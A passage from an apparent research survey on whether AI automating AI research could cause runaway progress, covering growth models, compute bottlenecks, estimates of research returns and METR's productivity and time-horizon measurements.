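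A rule like this could hold if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred the same formula in 2003 because it never reaches infinity.

Ord admits that A × log A lies in a very narrow zone between exponential growth and a mathematical singularity, and that either of Jones's two effects could easily push progress out of that zone. This possibility would matter little if AI improved continuously, but AI does not improve that way.

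### Generation times and the singularity theorem

AI improves in rounds, because researchers must design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a speaker. The sound grows in steps because it takes time to travel from the speaker to the microphone. When they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts only about a tenth of a second, so a continuous equation describes the growth well enough. A round of AI improvement, however, can take months or years.

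If every round takes the same time, a mathematical singularity is impossible, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, progress at a speed of A² would reach infinity in the continuous equation, but in rounds of fixed length it is only doubly exponential, like the sequence from 2 to 65,536. Strong feedback with a fixed generation time therefore normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

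Ord's singularity theorem covers rounds of varying length. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

- the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total;
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

The proof is short. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A has a ceiling. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and A passes every level by then.

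The condition on time is strict. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so they cannot produce a singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. The condition on gains is easier to meet. If the times shrink quickly enough, adding 1 to A in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on.

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the work of doubling it. After two years, the AIs doing this work run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite. This assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research as the last, which has not been true of computer chips.

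Solomonoff's series also requires rounds that last a day, then an hour, then a second. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily short. An AI agent can already rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

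A lower limit on generation time rules out infinite speed in finite time, but still allows very fast progress. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months. After that, computing speed doubles every month, or increases 4,096-fold each year. Ord finds a trajectory of this general kind quite plausible, with growth rising from a human-paced exponential to a much faster machine-paced one, then levelling off as improvements run out.

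Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar speed limit from a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. This number is the research boost that an improvement passes on to successor systems, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, the improvement can grow by at most 50 percent every six months, however much research a company does in each cycle.

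In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more compute speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that AI improvement has become self-amplifying. The number could also pass 1 some time before anyone noticed an acceleration, so the lack of a noticeable acceleration is weak evidence that it is still below 1.

Companies can also cross the threshold together when none of them would cross it alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to another worth 0.6 as much at the same company and one worth 0.5 as much at its rival. The reproduction number is then 1.1 for the pair but only 0.6 for each company alone, so an estimate of r from a single company could miss this effect.

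### Compute that labour cannot replace

Everything so far treats labour as the only input to research. But AI researchers also need compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine labour L and research compute K into a single quantity of research effort, using a standard formula from economics. When the two inputs have equal weight, it is:

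Research effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The example shows how much σ matters by starting with one unit of each input and multiplying labour by a million while compute stays fixed. The right-hand column gives Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth, rewritten in terms of λ and β.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort multiplies by | Growth runs away only if |
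|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | β is below 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | λ/2 is greater than β |
| 2 | about 250,000 | λ is greater than β |

The earlier condition, r above 1, applies unchanged only when the elasticity is above 1. At exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its share of research effort, which is half in this example. Below 1, adding labour eventually stops helping, and runaway progress is possible only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could produce runaway progress without AI.

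An elasticity below 1 still allows a large one-off speed-up. If compute had a weight of only a tenth in the formula, with the elasticity still at 0.5, unlimited labour would multiply research effort by ten. With λ at 0.5, progress would then be about three times as fast, which is well short of a runaway or of a year's progress in five weeks. With λ closer to 1, the speed-up would approach ten times.

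The model's results also depend on what counts as an experiment. In another version, Whitfill and Wu replace research compute with the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its best model. Better algorithms don't increase this number, because they make the experiments and the best model more powerful by the same factor.

Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms would relieve the shortage. If researchers could train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. This would help only if people building far larger systems could still learn from such experiments. Forethought thinks they often could, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, learning from experiments a thousandth of the size gives a company a one-time,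 thousandfold increase in useful experiments. This changes the condition for a runaway only if AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

AI researchers might do that. They could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or choose research that needs less compute. The disagreement is over whether these savings continue from one generation to the next or run out after a few. The formula doesn't determine which will happen, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of 1.

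### Tasks that only people can do

Resources other than compute could also run short. Tadepalli models AI research as a large number of tasks, all necessary to some degree, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute for running AI researchers. In this model, AI improves in capability, the share of tasks it can do, and in efficiency, the amount it gets done per unit of compute on those tasks.

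Greater efficiency alone eventually stops helping because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply human researchers' output by at most 4. The limit is 100 if AI can do 90 percent of them and 10,000 if it can do 99 percent. These limits are high because people stop doing the automated tasks and concentrate on the rest.

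Greater capability alone isn't enough either, because if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same compute over all of them.

Tadepalli's condition for a runaway therefore has two parts. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. Then both of these have to be above 1:

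- efficiency returns, λη/β;
- capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β), where σ is now the elasticity between tasks.

In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether growth speeds up. If η is 1, the efficiency returns equal r, so r must be above 1 for growth to speed up, but that is no longer enough.

In Tadepalli's model, progress can therefore run away even though people always have some task left, if their share shrinks fast enough. This makes the theory easier to test, because researchers can measure how quickly automation is spreading now but cannot observe a fully automated laboratory. When Tadepalli put recent data into the model, 49 percent of simulated cases ended in a runaway, with efficiency usually the weaker of the two. However, the model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments or training, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu study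 cannot occur in it.

### Training runs and data

Long training runs put a lower limit on generation time. A company with any number of brilliant AI researchers may still have to wait two months for the next model to finish training.

Forethought answers that the company could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, the company could make the next training run a third as long and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If it kept doing this, a 60-day run would be followed by runs of 20 days, about 7 days, then about 2. However many runs there were, they would take no more than 90 days in total. This is Solomonoff's series again, and it meets the time condition in Ord's theorem as long as the runs keep shrinking.

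Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concluded that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it. In its spreadsheet model, an explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. With an initial run of 100 days, the explosion lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. That delay would matter to anyone hoping to react in time, but ten months is still very fast compared with ordinary technological progress.

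Training also needs compute, and some algorithms are useful only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula in which capabilities equal T × A, where T is training compute, as long as A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capabilities are capped at T × T. They included this formula because of evidence that past algorithmic progress mostly benefited the largest training runs. If progress has to work that way, a software explosion on fixed hardware would soon stall. But researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, AI researchers who had to work with fixed hardware could look for a different kind of improvement.

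Data could be a bottleneck too. Companies improve their training data by filtering the internet and paying human experts, which works less well once AI is better than the experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that this would slow an explosion, because AI would have to produce better data than any that exists. It argues that AI could do this, since reinforcement learning (training on the results of a system's own attempts) can already produce data of superhuman quality. The argument is most convincing for work a computer can check, such as mathematics, and much less convincing for work where it is hard to tell whether an answer is good.

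### Narrow progress, short spurts and investment

How far an acceleration would spread also depends on how easy the work is to check. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop in which AI improves AI into links and measure each by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. Suppose that 1 percent better software makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capable AI makes software research 0.5 percent faster. The strength of the loop is the product of the two, 0.4. The level of the software also affects progress directly, through the exponent 1 − β in Jones's equation, which adds 0.5 if β is 0.5. Progress accelerates only if the total is above 1, and here it is 0.9.

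If better software translates one for one into AI labour, as in the simple model, the total is λ + 1 − β and the condition is again that λ is greater than β. Modelling the links separately allows one of them to weaken and shows which capabilities are part of the loop.

Only the capabilities that help with AI research feed back into it. Cunningham and colleagues call these capabilities narrow, and those that matter to the wider economy broad. As AI got better at optimising algorithms, it could speed up its own progress at that task, while its ability to run a business or treat a patient improved at the usual pace. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and software engineering.

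Faster progress in one narrow area might spread to other areas. For example, an AI system trying only to do better on a research benchmark could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

Even within AI research, an acceleration may be temporary. If half the compute in a process goes to one algorithm and half to another, and AI can improve only the first, progress on that algorithm may speed up dramatically. But once it needs almost no compute, the whole process is still only about twice as efficient. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50 percent of the chip's maximum, it can get at most twice as good. Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary growth spurts are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. A few months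 of acceleration would satisfy the mathematical condition at the time but would be little evidence of what would happen the following year.

Every limit so far in this section comes from holding something fixed, usually compute. In reality, more capable AI earns money and attracts investors, and companies use the money to buy more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these investment loops to the software loop. If better software again translates one for one into AI labour, the software loop contributes r, and progress accelerates when r plus the strength of the investment loops is above 1. With an r of 0.8, progress would slow down on fixed hardware, but it would accelerate if investment added 0.3.

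The investment loop can work even if algorithms don't improve, because better AI earns money to pay for more training compute, which makes better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening at the level of individual companies. The investment loop is slower than the software loop because it needs new chips, data centres and power. It could therefore sustain an acceleration over several years, but it is much less likely to produce years of progress in a few months.

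### What the equations leave out

Nearly all these models keep their exponents constant, which cannot be right forever. Forethought notes that r has to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. If r starts above 1, progress speeds up until r drops below 1 and then slows down. The size of an explosion would depend on when that drop happens, which can't be determined just from knowing that r starts above 1.

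For the same reason, measurements taken now can only suggest what will happen later. Ord shows that whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its entire future course, so measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out a singularity without an assumption about the formula the curve follows. If AI capabilities grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, they would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. Many people would still take the first three months for the start of a mathematical singularity.

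It is not even clear what A should measure. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, but only because its reliability has reached 100 percent on a particular set of tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a similar measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50 percent success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect performance on tasks like those in METR's test, but the system could still be bad at other things.

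The equations also omit changes in public opinion. Forethought suggests that the public might demand restrictions when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. That could keep growth close to exponential, which would otherwise require r to be exactly 1. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would do little to stop a software explosion on chips that companies already own, but it directly weakens the feedback loop that runs through investment.

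## What past research data say about diminishing returns and compute limits

So far, estimates of the exponents in these equations come almost entirely from data on research done by people. The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. For fields with a measurable output, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, they defined research productivity as the output's yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so a laboratory machine counts as the number of researchers its price could have hired.

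In 2014, it took about eighteen times as many researchers as in 1971 to keep up with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of about eighteen.

An eighteenfold rise in effort is just over four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in the same 43 years. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold of 1, so returns diminished less severely than the rise in effort suggests. This didn't lead to runaway growth, because the threshold matters only when the technology being improved also does the research, and twice as many transistors don't do twice as much chip research.

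The value of r for the American economy as a whole is very different. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports Bloom and colleagues' estimate as about 0.32 and its own replication as 0.25. Because r varies so much from one area to another, other fields are a poor guide to AI software.

### Chess engines and other software

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found its best software data in computer chess. Whenever developers improve Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, they estimate how many Elo points the change adds. Epoch AI converted these points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. It measured effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting r was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value is probably below 1 but could be slightly above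 it.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), the method paper behind the estimates, shows a sudden jump in Stockfish's efficiency in 2020, when developers introduced neural networks. Even these data miss part of the effort behind that jump, because a count of Stockfish tests leaves out the years of work that other people had put into neural networks.

Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and programs that solve two kinds of mathematical problem. Here it had only an average rate of progress for each field, and it measured effort by counting the different authors who published relevant work. It started with a wide range of possible values for r, and one data point per field narrowed that range only slightly. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly. Epoch AI put more weight on chess and concluded that the data were not strong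 evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

Later work has often reused these numbers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a default return to software research of 1.25, citing Erdil and colleagues. Values slightly above 1 therefore appear in several places, but they are not independent evidence.

### Estimates for AI research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill applied the same statistical method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90 percent chance that r lies between 1.07 and 3.21. The ranges for the other fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so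 r could easily be below the threshold in either.

Chan and colleagues then calculated what these estimates would imply if AI did all the research. They started from one software doubling every 4.5 months and ignored shortages of compute and data. Each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

This calculation uses the average λ from the three fields, which is 1.4. Taken literally, that value means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Ho and Whitfill call such exponents unrealistic but hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either λ or β alone. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

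Counting papers also misses much of what goes on inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using figures for OpenAI from late 2022 on. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The software efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year. These figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

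These values don't account for a shortage of compute. If compute for experiments stays fixed, the elasticity of substitution is 1 and labour's share is a third, then r has to be three times as high for runaway progress. This is equivalent to dividing the estimates of r by three, which lowers the central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and leaves even the top of the range for language models only just above 1.

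Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden are more optimistic about a runaway. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it for what they expect to be different once AI does the research:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
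| More efficient training also produces more capable AI (multiply by 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the initial training (multiply by 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent algorithms for (multiply by 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits (subtract 0.5) | 1.2 |

Their range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, is a judgement, not a result from the data. It extends a factor of three either side of the median and implies about a 60 percent chance that r is above 1.

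The final figure depends heavily on the first adjustment. Toy machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden used 2. Without this step, the final figure would be about 0.6. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Computer vision is closer to modern AI than chess is, but Epoch AI trusted its chess data more. Applying the same adjustments to the chess estimate of 0.83 gives about 0.7.

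Davidson and Houlden disagree most with Ho and Whitfill over compute. Davidson and Houlden take off a quarter when compute for experiments stops growing, whereas Ho and Whitfill's calculation takes off two thirds. Using the larger cut would lower the table's last line to about 0.5. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the best models. Those models have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of such experiments companies can run has never increased much, yet software has still improved.

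### Why papers and staff are weak measures of effort

All these estimates divide progress by effort, so an error in counting effort makes r wrong too. If software efficiency doubles ten times while the number of specialists in the field also doubles ten times, r is 1. But if the relevant workforce includes neighbouring fields, and that larger group has doubled only five times, r is 2.

It is hard to decide which research to count. Language models use residual connections, which carry information past layers of a network and came largely from computer vision. Counting only papers on language leaves that work out, but counting all papers on vision would include many that are irrelevant to language. Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures have a similar problem, because the company also uses ideas from universities. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including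 them would raise r.

Staff counts also have faults. The available figures often mix researchers with salespeople, and a company that doubles its research staff may have to hire less able people. Erdil and colleagues add that money has the same problem in a large field, because doubling the budget can raise wages instead of doubling the research. Some of the progress attributed to staff may also come from growing compute, which would make r look too high.

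Bloom and colleagues knew about these difficulties. They wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't estimate the total effort. They reported only the cases they were most confident in.

Erdil and colleagues found that often no available measure of research effort predicts progress better than ignoring effort altogether. The historical record therefore contains much less information about r than the decimal places in its estimates suggest, though this doesn't mean research effort is useless.

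The measure of output is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although the arrival of models that reason at length before answering may have increased that rate.

### Whether labour can replace compute

How much to reduce r for a compute shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from companies' choices. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by buying much more of it per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

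The first version of the analysis, which counts raw compute, gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that level, a growing AI workforce could largely make up for fixed compute. The second version, which counts experiments close to the size of the best models, gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

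An invented example shows why the answer flips. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and a company gives each researcher three times as much compute. That shift towards the cheaper input implies an elasticity of about 1.6. Now suppose the company buys the same computers, but the largest training runs have grown fourfold and experiments have to grow with them. Each experiment then costs twice as much, and each researcher runs only a quarter fewer, which implies an elasticity of about 0.4.

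Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They have better figures for raw compute, but if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result.

A more basic weakness is that no company published its research compute year by year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments using the rest. A different ratio would not matter if it had stayed the same over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

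If the number of experiments really was constant, the second version's near-zero elasticity implies that total research effort hardly grew in a decade, however many people the companies hired. Software should then have improved more and more slowly as ideas got harder to find. Nobody has found such a slowdown, though the evidence on the pace of software progress is weak. It seems more likely than not that people can substitute for experiments to some degree, but this is far from showing that the elasticity is above 1.

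### Gains that depend on scale

Limited compute can also slow progress by making new algorithms less useful. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform equally well.

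Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains together gives 21.7x, but the researchers measured only 7.9x when they combined the improvements. Including estimates from other work for things they hadn't tested, such as better training data, still left the total below 100x at small scale.

Much of the missing progress seems to come from inventions that save more compute in larger training runs. The main one is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated a factor of about 350. Another factor of 3.7 came from correcting how developers divide compute between making a model larger and training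 it on more text.

Altogether they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or nearly 12 doublings. These two changes produced 88 percent of the doublings. The estimate is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it doesn't cover what developers have invented since 2023.

The usual rate of algorithmic progress is hard to interpret because an algorithm's benefit can depend on how much compute is used. If a company trains the same Transformer with more compute every year, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM keeps growing, so algorithms seem to improve even though nobody has invented a new one. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a series of recent models would show gains of 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but none when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

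This is a reason to expect smaller software gains from an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware than the historical trend suggests. A company with a lot of compute would still get the full benefit of the next invention as important as the Transformer, but old inventions would stop becoming more valuable every year. The next major invention would also be harder to find if it looked unimpressive in small experiments. AI researchers might still find algorithms that suit fixed hardware.

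### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combined much of this evidence to check whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. One point is a small step; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

In their condition, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1. They could estimate two of them:

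- **Returns to research effort.** They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, based on the 2024 study that Gundlach and colleagues re-examined. They assumed that research effort triples too, because staff at leading companies had been growing two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Equal growth rates give an r of 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** Across existing models, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more ECI points, or 6.5 points for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of compute. They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

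The third number is how much one more ECI point raises research effort. It has to be at least 15 percent, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1.

The threshold makes intuitive sense. Gaining one ECI point takes algorithms about 15 percent better. When r is 1, research effort then has to rise by 15 percent to keep the same pace, because further progress has become harder. If the better model adds more effort than that, progress speeds up.

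No study has measured the third number directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from using AI in a survey. That works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded.

That is below 15 percent, and even 9 percent may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also refers to people's own tasks, and people are only one input to research. If labour makes up a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures, the 9 percent falls to about 3 percent.

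But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, and companies have released newer models since.

The threshold itself is just as uncertain. The table keeps their other assumptions and changes only the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, using estimates that they cite:

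| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their assumption) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all software, lower estimate) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all software, higher estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest growth rate, the estimate of 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, to about 23 percent if effort were growing fivefold a year instead of threefold. Even with threefold growth, the threshold would double to about 31 percent if better algorithms added only half as much capability as the same increase in compute, which the work on scale dependence makes plausible.

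So the comparison of 9 with 15 percent is modest evidence that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. It is weak evidence about how close AI is to that point, because the difference between the two numbers is smaller than the uncertainty in either.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

Past returns come from human researchers whose supply of compute kept growing, so even with a perfect measurement of those returns, nobody could tell how much a workforce of near-identical AI copies would achieve.

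It is also unknown how much extra intelligence contributes to research. Ho and Whitfill note that r would be higher if more intelligent researchers contributed far more than additional ones. But intelligence itself has plausibly grown much more slowly than software efficiency, so using it as the outcome would lower r.

Another problem is that human research effort has never grown by several orders of magnitude within a few years. When applied to such fast growth, the Jones equation implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, although they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much additional researchers can contribute at once. This version is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is also harder to estimate.

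Some researchers would rather run experiments than analyse the historical data further. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and measure how much each team improves an algorithm, or test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, and using AI labour to reduce the cost. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both would cost even less. The most informative test would be at the scale of the best models, but very few organisations have enough compute to run it.

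## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research

Cheaper tests already compare AI with experienced people on parts of the work: programming, choosing experiments and speeding up training code. The earliest test had poor results for AI, but it used tools that are now well out of date.

### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. The trial had 16 experienced open-source developers work on projects they had known for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each of 246 tasks. When the developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20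 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

The slowdown has since ended, but the fact that the developers misjudged their own speed is still a reason to distrust self-reports. One example is a survey by METR (2026), in which technical staff reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains in the value of their work.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial does not establish a speed-up.

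METR still thinks it likely that AI was making developers faster by early 2026, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was banned. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR is now redesigning the study.

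Neither trial was about AI research as such. Faster programming speeds up research only to the extent that programming was holding it up.

### How long a task AI can complete

Tests of AI working alone avoid the problem of finding people willing to work without it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks in a set of over a hundred and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

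METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

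Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Stronger models have come out since. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

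The trend is more informative than any single value. With a larger task set, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. Switching to the larger set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent, so individual estimates depend partly on METR's choice of tasks.

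The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers automatically. The professionals who set the human times were new to each task, so a 12-hour horizon means 12 hours of work for a capable new hire. Someone who knew the project might finish much sooner. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do.

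### Choosing experiments

An AI system could write excellent code and still waste a laboratory's compute on pointless experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure research judgment separately from coding skill in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of eight open-ended research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The person or model being tested describes experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code for every participant. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of use on a single Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

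For comparison, they recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

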